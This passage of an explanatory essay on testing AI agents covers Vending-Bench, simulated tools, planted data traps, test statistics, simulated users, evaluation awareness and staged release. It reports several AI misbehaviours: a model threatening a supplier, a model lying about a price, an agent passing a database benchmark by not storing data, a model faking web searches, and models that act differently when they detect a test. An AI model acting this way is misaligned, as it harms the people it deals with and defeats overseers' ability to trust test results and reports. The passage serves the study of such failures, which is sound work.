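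Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before its goods arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to him every day with growing threats, and eventually gave him one second to pay $30,926.50. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread an email, realised from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine, and went back to selling.

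The table shows some of the results. Net worth includes unsold goods at their wholesale price.

| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
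| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Sonnet made more than two and a half times as much as the human on average, but it sold nothing in at least one run. Backlund and Petersson don't count how many runs the delivery mistake ruined, so their study shows that different models made this mistake but not how often.

Another possible explanation is that the agents went wrong once their history no longer fitted in their input. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its input filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the input filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. Nine averages aren't much data, but they don't suggest that a full input was the main cause.

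The delivery mistake arose from an ordinary ambiguity in an email, and nobody had planted it. The best argument for long-running simulated worlds is that they can reveal false assumptions like this one, which the testers didn't think of. They are much less useful for measuring how often an agent makes a particular assumption, because each run unfolds differently and may never reach the same situation.

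### Newer models in the same business

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Deliveries can be late, suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. This gives an agent more chances to make a false assumption, though it also has better tools for notes and reminders.

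In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the runs are longer and scored differently. Still, Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of decline, so the collapses of 2025 seem to have become rare among them. Epoch AI's short description of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, says Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

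Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after placing only small orders and so missing the wholesale discounts. It suspected that it was in a test and that the businesses it dealt with were fake.

Andon Labs reads the logs to find which assumptions an agent got wrong along the way, because the agent's balance doesn't show them. In one case quoted in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

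Knowing the true state also helps distinguish a mistake from a lie. Models often misremember prices, so in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a false statement counts as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's input at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid a supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, a price the first supplier had refused to give.

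That example is convincing because the false price matches the refused discount. But the general rule seems too harsh on the model. In the failed team runs described earlier, agents regularly overlooked evidence in their own input, so even if the correct price was in the model's input, that doesn't prove the model took it into account.

### Tools imitated by a language model

Vending-Bench needed a program for its money, stock and customers, and writing one for every tool an agent might use takes a long time. A faster method is to have a second language model simulate the tools. The agent sends a request, such as a command to list the files in a folder, and the second model uses the tool's description and the exchange so far to write a plausible reply. ToolEmu, from 2023, was an early system of this kind. A tester can create a rare fault by describing it in a sentence, without breaking a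 real service.

The second model may generate replies without any stored record of the simulated environment. For example, it might confirm at step 3 that it has saved a file, then leave the file out of a list at step 9. With no record to settle whether the file exists, the tester cannot tell whether the agent was wrong to rely on it. The test then lacks the main advantage of a simulation, which is that the tester knows the true state of the environment.

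A language model simulating an environment is more likely to make errors as the task gets more complicated. For example, a single payment should reduce a balance, close an invoice and release a delivery, and the model has to track all three changes. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests language models as simulators, cites earlier work in which models' predictions became less accurate as the number of linked changes grew.

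*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to simulate an agent's environment, and its evaluation compares each simulated reply with the real tool's reply. Facts such as identifiers and error messages must match exactly. The reply must also be consistent with earlier steps, and the simulator must reproduce awkward cases such as empty results and items that don't exist.

To expose silent errors, a simulator most needs to reproduce the awkward behavior of real tools. Dip and colleagues found that a real research database may ignore a misnamed filter and return a normal-looking count. If the simulator instead replies that no such filter exists, the agent will correct its request and pass a test it would have failed with the real database.

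*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes another system, in which a model with only 8 billion parameters simulates the tools' replies. A judge model read 100 runs and gave the replies an average of 4.82 out of 5, with 4.72 for internal consistency. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with real replies, because it shows only that the text looked right to another model. However, the system is meant for training agents, and plausible replies may be good enough for that.

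Two other designs avoid much of the problem by relying less on the model. *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulates its tools in ordinary code. The paper checked 14 simulated tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded exchanges with the real ones, including 25 failed exchanges. It recreated the real app's state before each comparison so that the simulator wouldn't fail merely because a user was missing from its database.

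*Firefly* (2026) replays recorded replies from real services, and 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies. If no recorded request fits, the simulator returns an error instead of inventing a reply. This keeps false information out of the run, but it also gives the agent a clear warning where the real service might have failed without one. A team that wants to test for silent errors would have to add faults that don't trigger an error message.

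Vending-Bench probably has the best setup for exposing these errors, with a program that tracks the facts and a language model that writes the emails. But the emails can still contradict the facts. If a supplier's email promises a discount that the program doesn't apply, the tester needs to know that the agent's false assumption came from the simulator.

### Traps in the data

A long simulation may take weeks of simulated time to produce a false assumption. Testers can instead plant an error, choosing what it is and where it occurs. DiscRun-Bench similarly uses traps that already exist in data, and its scoring program has their locations.

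*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, presents a test for agents that prepare raw data for analysis. One example is a file that lists the companies in the S&P 500 share index, with all the companies for each date in a single cell, separated by commas. An agent that read only the first name in each cell would produce a neat table that seemed to cover the whole index but included only one company per date.

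The benchmark has ten families of tasks with 33 variants in total. Variants in a family share the same data and traps, but in one the prompt gives no warning, and in others it points to a particular trap. Comparing them helps separate an agent's ability to discover a trap from its ability to handle one it has been warned about. Most tests mix these two abilities together.

A program checks the agent's data against the correct values. It also searches the written answer for keywords that indicate a warning about each trap. This gives two further measures:

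discovery rate = traps mentioned without a hint ÷ traps that the prompt didn't name

execution rate = target traps mentioned ÷ target traps

The targets are the traps the agent must mention to pass that variant. An agent can get the data right and mention no traps, which Chen and Arifuzzaman call silent execution. The user can't tell whether such an agent handled the trap deliberately or happened to choose the right method. Another agent might describe every trap and still get the numbers wrong. According to the paper, these two cases fall into different outcome categories, but its scoring rules seem to label both "partial", so only the separate rates distinguish them.

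Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 57% of the traps that the prompt didn't name, and 76% of the target traps in the variants with a hint. Adding a planning step before the work and a check afterwards raised these figures to 74% and 93%. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that many warnings were missing because nothing in the harness had prompted the model to give them. They showed this for only one model, and two weaker ones didn't benefit from the added steps.

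Failure rates varied widely between traps, which the averages don't show. Haiku failed to mention a unit that needed converting in 1 of 19 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But when the format described in the documentation didn't match the data, Haiku missed the mismatch in all 18 cases and Sonnet in 18 of 19. For a team that works with old documentation, that result matters much more than the overall rate.

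The "execution rate" measures what the agent mentions rather than what it does, so the name is somewhat misleading. In one run, GPT-4o mini repeated the documentation's terms in its explanation, but its code did something else. A keyword search can't detect this mismatch, so a test also needs the check on the data.

Tests can produce false failures too. In 22 of 147 runs, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the scoring program rejected it. Almost half of the improvement in Haiku's task score came from scoring answers more leniently. A team should read a sample of the rejected runs before blaming the agent.

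### Testing one assumption at a time

A team can use the same ideas to test its own agent. The first job is to list the assumptions that a task rests on. One way is to take a successful run and ask of each action what had to be true for it to make sense. For the vending business, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Altered version | Where the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
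| The order arrived on the expected date | It arrives two days late | Storeroom list |
| The supplier charges the price it quoted | It charges 20% more | Bank statement |
| The supplier is still trading | It has closed | Web search, unanswered emails |
| The second agent filled the machine | It filled half the slots | Machine's stock list |
| The customer asking for a refund bought something | There was no such sale | Sales log |

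If there is nothing to put in the last column, the altered version will measure luck and provide little information about the agent, though that may still be a reason to change the tools.

The list of assumptions can get long, so it makes sense to start with those that lead to actions the agent can't undo, such as payments. The team then makes one assumption false at a time, because if the delivery is late and the price is also wrong, an agent that looks into the price may discover the missing goods by accident.

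Each altered version needs a matching clean version, with the same starting state and the same messages up to the point where the agent could discover the difference. Without clean runs, an agent that distrusts every delivery would get a perfect score for noticing late ones, although it would be useless in practice. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the team has to run both versions many times.

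Repeating whole simulations is expensive. According to Andon Labs' figures, a simulated year costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 200 runs would cost about $21,000 with Sol or $162,000 with Astra. It is much cheaper to save the simulation shortly before the critical moment and start every run from there, as in the frozen-state experiments in the previous section.

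For each run, the team records four things:

- whether the agent noticed that the assumption was false
- how many steps passed between the first available evidence and the moment it noticed
- what it had changed by then, including payments, messages and its own notes
- the final state of the world, compared with the clean version

The team should decide in advance what counts as noticing a false assumption. Judging by the agent's actions is safer than judging by its words, because the two can differ, as they did for Mythos 5. The agent's remarks are still worth recording separately, since they show whether it missed the evidence or saw it and carried on.

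### A late delivery in 200 runs

Suppose an agent has ordered $300 of drinks. The supplier expects to deliver them on Tuesday and asks for payment once they have arrived. The drinks are in the storeroom on Tuesday morning in the clean version of the simulation, but don't arrive until Thursday in the altered version. The agent can find out which version it is in only by checking the storeroom. An agent that assumes the drinks arrived on the expected date will pay on Tuesday without checking.

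The team counts an altered run as noticed if the agent acts as though the goods are still missing at any time before Thursday's delivery. Imagine that this happens in 60 of 200 altered runs. The estimated rate of noticing is

60 / 200 = 30%

and the usual approximation for a 95% interval gives

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.06

or about 24% to 36%. With 6 out of 20 runs the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would stretch from about 10% to 50%. Five runs per model, as in Vending-Bench, are enough to discover that a mistake happens but far too few to measure how often.

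This interval covers only one scenario, and it treats the runs as independent. If the team spread the 200 runs over ten different orders, the 20 runs for each order would tend to resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same order, they would contain about as much information as

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 42

independent runs. The interval would then be about 16% to 44%. A wider interval is no reason to stick to a single order, because a result from ten orders says more about how the agent handles deliveries in general. If the team can afford more runs, it will usually learn more from new orders than from further repeats of the old ones.

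The clean runs show how much of the 30% reflects an ability to tell missing goods from delivered ones. If the agent treated delivered goods as missing in 10 of 200 clean runs, its false alarm rate would be 5%. That is 25 percentage points below the 30%, with an interval of roughly 18 to 32 points for the difference.

The average time agents take to notice an error can also mislead. Suppose that 40 of the 60 agents noticed before they paid and 20 noticed afterwards. The average delay for those 60 might be short, but it leaves out the 140 runs in which the agent never noticed. It is less misleading to report that the agent noticed before paying in 20% of all 200 runs, and before the goods arrived in 30%.

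### Runs that succeed by luck

In 40 of the 200 altered runs, the agent waited and paid on Thursday. In the other 160, it paid on Tuesday, before the drinks were in the storeroom. By Friday, all 200 runs could look correct, with the drinks in the storeroom and the supplier paid, so the agent would score 100% on a test that checked only the final state.

Suppose the supplier closed on Monday night and the drinks will never come. On Tuesday morning, the agent has the same messages as before, so it will pay again in about 160 of 200 runs, but this time it will lose $300. The agent is no worse than it was in the first test. GPT-5.1 was unlucky in the same way when it paid the supplier that had closed. The same early payment might have done no harm if the supplier had still been trading.

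Ordinary tests rarely reveal such habits, because most assumptions are true most of the time. Let f be the chance that an assumption is false in a way that does lasting damage, and v the chance that the agent checks it before acting. If nothing else goes wrong, the share of runs with a good final state is

1 − f(1 − v)

If the assumption is false in 2% of runs (f = 0.02), an agent that checks it only 20% of the time will succeed in 98.4% of runs, and one that always checks will succeed in 100%. Few benchmarks have enough runs to detect that difference. In a test where the assumption is always false (f = 1), the two agents succeed in 20% and 100% of runs.

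An agent that has stopped working can also get a misleadingly high final score. Sonnet's lowest net worth in the original Vending-Bench was $476, apparently in the run where it tried to close the business and sold nothing. That is higher than the average for four of the other models, including GPT-4o, which sold 258 items per run. Doing nothing cost $2 a day, which was less than the cost of running the business badly.

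It isn't clear how common lucky successes are. Wang and colleagues found one run among 96 that had reached the right answer by a faulty process, but they were studying collections of team failures, where lucky successes would hardly ever appear. *AutoVend* (2026), another simulation of vending businesses, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It mentions newer tests that also score an agent's progress or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

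To find lucky runs, the tester can check whether the assumption behind each important action was true and whether the agent had evidence for it. These two checks give four possible results for the payment on Tuesday.

| | Goods had arrived | Goods had not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had evidence of arrival | Sound payment | Agent misled by false evidence |
| Agent had no evidence | Lucky payment | Unfounded payment |

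An agent has good grounds to pay if it has seen the drinks in the storeroom list, even if it wasn't checking for them when it opened the list. The clean runs are also useful because they show how often the agent pays without having looked.

The final state is still worth recording if the tester compares all of it with the clean version. In the Alex Turner run, checking only for a cloned repository and a running server would not have revealed the renamed account.

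## What can a simulation fail to show?

In the late-delivery test, the simulator's builders made the storeroom list always correct, so an agent that reads it before paying gets full marks. In a real business, a worker might tick off a delivery when the lorry arrives, before checking what is in it. The same agent could then pay for goods that never came, using the list as evidence that they had. Running the simulation more times wouldn't reveal this problem, because the builders and the agent both trust the list.

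### A fast database that stored nothing

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish two ways in which a test can miss what matters. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they write down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a representation of the surroundings, not a language model.)

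Their main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent had to speed one up. Its version ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark's test data followed a predictable pattern, so the new version recalculated each value on request.

The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever data its users give it. The model gap was that real data doesn't follow the benchmark's pattern. Less predictable test data would have exposed the shortcut, but the requirement would still have been unwritten.

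The test relied on the false assumption that a database that returned the right values had stored them. The agent may not have assumed anything false. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to state the requirement to store values either.

A team can narrow both gaps with fuller requirements and a more detailed simulator, but it generally can't establish that it has closed them. After adding detail to the simulator, the team faces the same question about the new version. Nobody can list everything that might happen to a vending business, for example. The exceptions are small, closed problems. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255, has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a tester can check them all.

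Extra reviewers don't help much if they all work from the same documents. Someone who works in the storeroom could immediately tell them that the list is sometimes wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a proposal for checking software written by agents, similarly relies on human approval for the requirement gap and on evidence from the running system for the model gap.

### Customers who are too helpful

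Many simulations use a language model to play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this changes the results. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, then had 31 language models play customers in the same tasks. The agent serving the customers was GPT-5.2 throughout.

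The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when it worked with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models simulating people, up to 77.8%. A team that tested the agent using the model with the highest rate would see about 22 failures in every 100 tasks, compared with about 36 with people.

Simulated customers tended to be more polite than real ones and to give more information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A person might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", whereas a simulator might supply a full name, an email address, an order number and the date. An agent might make a false assumption about any missing detail, so testing it with customers who supply everything hides its habit of guessing.

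Politeness can also make an agent look worse. A real customer may complain when something goes wrong, which gives the agent a reason to reconsider. Simulated customers more often tried a different approach without complaining. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations underestimated the agent on hard retail tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Its success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. So a team can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

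It is also hard to make a simulator more human by instructing it. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt based on their findings. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. With tasks grouped by difficulty, the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

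The study also found that people often disagreed with tau-bench's automatic score. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The automatic score allows only one expected result, so it can reject an acceptable alternative. But people's verdicts may also be wrong, because some people may have believed an agent that wrongly told them the task was done.

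Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. This is sensible for choosing between agents but less helpful for estimating how often one agent acts on a false assumption, because the ranking can hold even when all the rates are wrong. The people in the study were also playing a role, and someone whose own holiday is at stake may behave differently from both them and the simulators.

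### Can the agent tell that it is a test?

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary work. It might check the storeroom because a late delivery is the sort of trap that testers plant, then skip the check in ordinary work. Or it might take less care during the test because no real money is involved.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. (For Anthropic, the oldest model was also from its smallest class, so size may explain part of the trend.)

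These scores depend on the records as well as the models. Every judge in one comparison found real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike, so changing which models' conversations are included can change the ranking. Li and colleagues' benchmark also measures only whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they think about this unprompted or act on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models act on recognising that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that recognising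 a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

A model's output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

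These studies mostly concern safety behaviour, such as deception, and don't measure whether an agent checks its assumptions more carefully during a test. A team could measure this by running the late-delivery scenario with and without obvious signs that it is a test and comparing how often the agent looks in the storeroom.

Tests built from real conversations can be much harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a model write the next reply afresh. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then classified 98.9–100% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.12% of the replayed conversations and 5.38% of the real ones. The conventional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called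 "solution.py".

### When the real world looks like a test

A realistic detail is evidence that an agent is in the real world only if such details are less common in simulations. More realistic tests therefore make these details weaker evidence, and an agent used to such tests may mistake the real world for a test, as Anthropic's models did in the security exercises described earlier.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, which is a rough measure of this confusion. The figure probably overstates the problem, because many of the conversations classified as tests came from people trying out the model or looking for help with schoolwork. The copies also judged conversations that were already finished, and nothing depended on their answers.

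If the agent can't tell a test from real work, it should take the same care in both. That would make test results more informative, but the agent would have to treat simulated payments and servers as real even when it strongly suspects they aren't. This caution could make it refuse legitimate work in security exercises, so the brief needs to state which systems it may touch.

### What do 300 clean runs prove?

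Suppose that an agent fails with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the failure rate is 1%, so the agent could still fail 100 times in 10,000 tasks. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

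The limit can be much higher if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 repeats of each of ten orders, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given order. The repeats then add no information, and ten orders without a failure leave an upper limit of about 26%.

The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the check detects only 30% of them, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs is

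3 / (300 × 0.30) ≈ 3.3%

A simulator has an advantage here, because the tester can see the true state of the world.

Simulation results don't matter much if the simulated tasks don't resemble the real ones. Suppose the simulator covers 80% of the tasks the agent will meet. The clean runs put the failure rate on those tasks at no more than 1%, but the simulator didn't test the other 20%. In the worst case, the agent fails all of these, and its overall failure rate is almost 21%.

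Planted errors can give a much tighter limit. If a team makes the delivery late in all 300 runs and the agent always notices, the upper limit on its miss rate for late deliveries is 1%. If 2% of real deliveries are late, the upper limit is 0.02% of all orders. But this limit covers only one assumption, and the 2% has to come from data on real deliveries.

Detecting very rare errors takes far more runs. The break-ins that Anthropic reported in July occurred in about one run in 23,500. A tester would need around 70,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that rare.

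### Replaying real work

Real conversations are a good source of test cases because they contain requests that no tester would think to write. Williams and colleagues replayed them to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, across 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier GPT-5 models and compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Across these releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the usual tests in 7.

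Overall, the replays did no better than a much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. They did have smaller errors for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates had changed substantially, and a team most needs a forecast when rates change.

The largest error was in predicting how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The replayed conversations were real, but the researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service.

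Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools depend on files and services that have since changed. For internal coding sessions, the OpenAI team had a language model imitate the tools. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only versions of network services. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked these resources, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

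Replies that look right to the judge can still be false, as with the imitated tools described earlier. The team had also used this judge while improving the simulator.

The main weakness of replay for studying false assumptions is that a log doesn't include the true state of the world. If a user wrote that a server was only for testing, the log may contain nothing to show that it was live. The forecasts also excluded business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. Each replay covers only the model's next reply. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated further turns, but they were forecasting misbehaviour that a grader could recognise in a single reply, while a false assumption may do its damage much later.

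### Releasing the agent in stages

Krentsel and colleagues recommend following replay with a shadow deployment, in which the new system receives copies of real requests but its output doesn't reach users. They then recommend releasing the system to a small group of users, and to more as the evidence improves.

A shadow deployment gives the agent current requests and real data without letting it do harm. It works less well once the agent acts. If a shadow agent orders drinks, no drinks arrive, so its later steps need either a simulated delivery or a real one that somebody else ordered. A team can still compare the agent's first important decision with what the existing system or a human did.

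A release to a small group removes this problem because the actions are real. Suppose the group produces 100 tasks and the agent fails on 1% of them. The chance of at least one failure is about 63%, but the team still has to notice it. Automatic health checks may keep passing, as they did during the personal assistant's eight weeks of incidents. A wrong payment may come to light only at the end of the month, so the small release has to run at least until then. If the team widens the release after a week with no visible errors, it has tested mainly for errors that show up within a week.

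### Watching the agent and updating the simulator

Some assumptions become false only after release, when a supplier changes its terms or a software update changes how a tool behaves. No earlier test can rule these out. Krentsel and colleagues suggest turning each important assumption into a monitor, a small program that keeps checking whether the assumption still holds. For the vending business, a monitor could block any payment for goods that aren't in the storeroom, even if the agent hadn't checked.

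A monitor written from the same documents as the simulator can miss the same errors. If it reads the faulty storeroom list, it will approve the payment too. The monitor needs a separate source, such as a sensor or a person's count. The team can also have the agent ask for help with unfamiliar cases. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds under $100 should pass its first four-figure refund to a person.

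When the team finds an error, it can help stop the mistake from returning by adding the circumstances to the simulator and testing every later version of the agent against them. But the new scenario has to be broader than the original incident, or the agent may learn to handle only one late delivery from one supplier. Keeping some variants out of development and testing the agent on them helps reveal whether this has happened.

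The collection of scenarios also needs maintenance. Krentsel and colleagues compare it to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose rules became inconsistent and hard to maintain as they accumulated. For example, a rule that doubles the waiting time for a slow service should be removed once the service is fixed.

A more serious weakness is that the team can add an error to the simulator only after finding it. The simulator will therefore include errors that cause complaints but not silent ones, and it may get steadily better at testing for errors that people would have noticed anyway. To correct this, the team can check a random sample of finished tasks, including those that seem successful, by counting the stock or calling the supplier. If 300 independent tasks pass and the check would have caught any failure, the 1% limit applies to the agent's real work, at least until that work changes.
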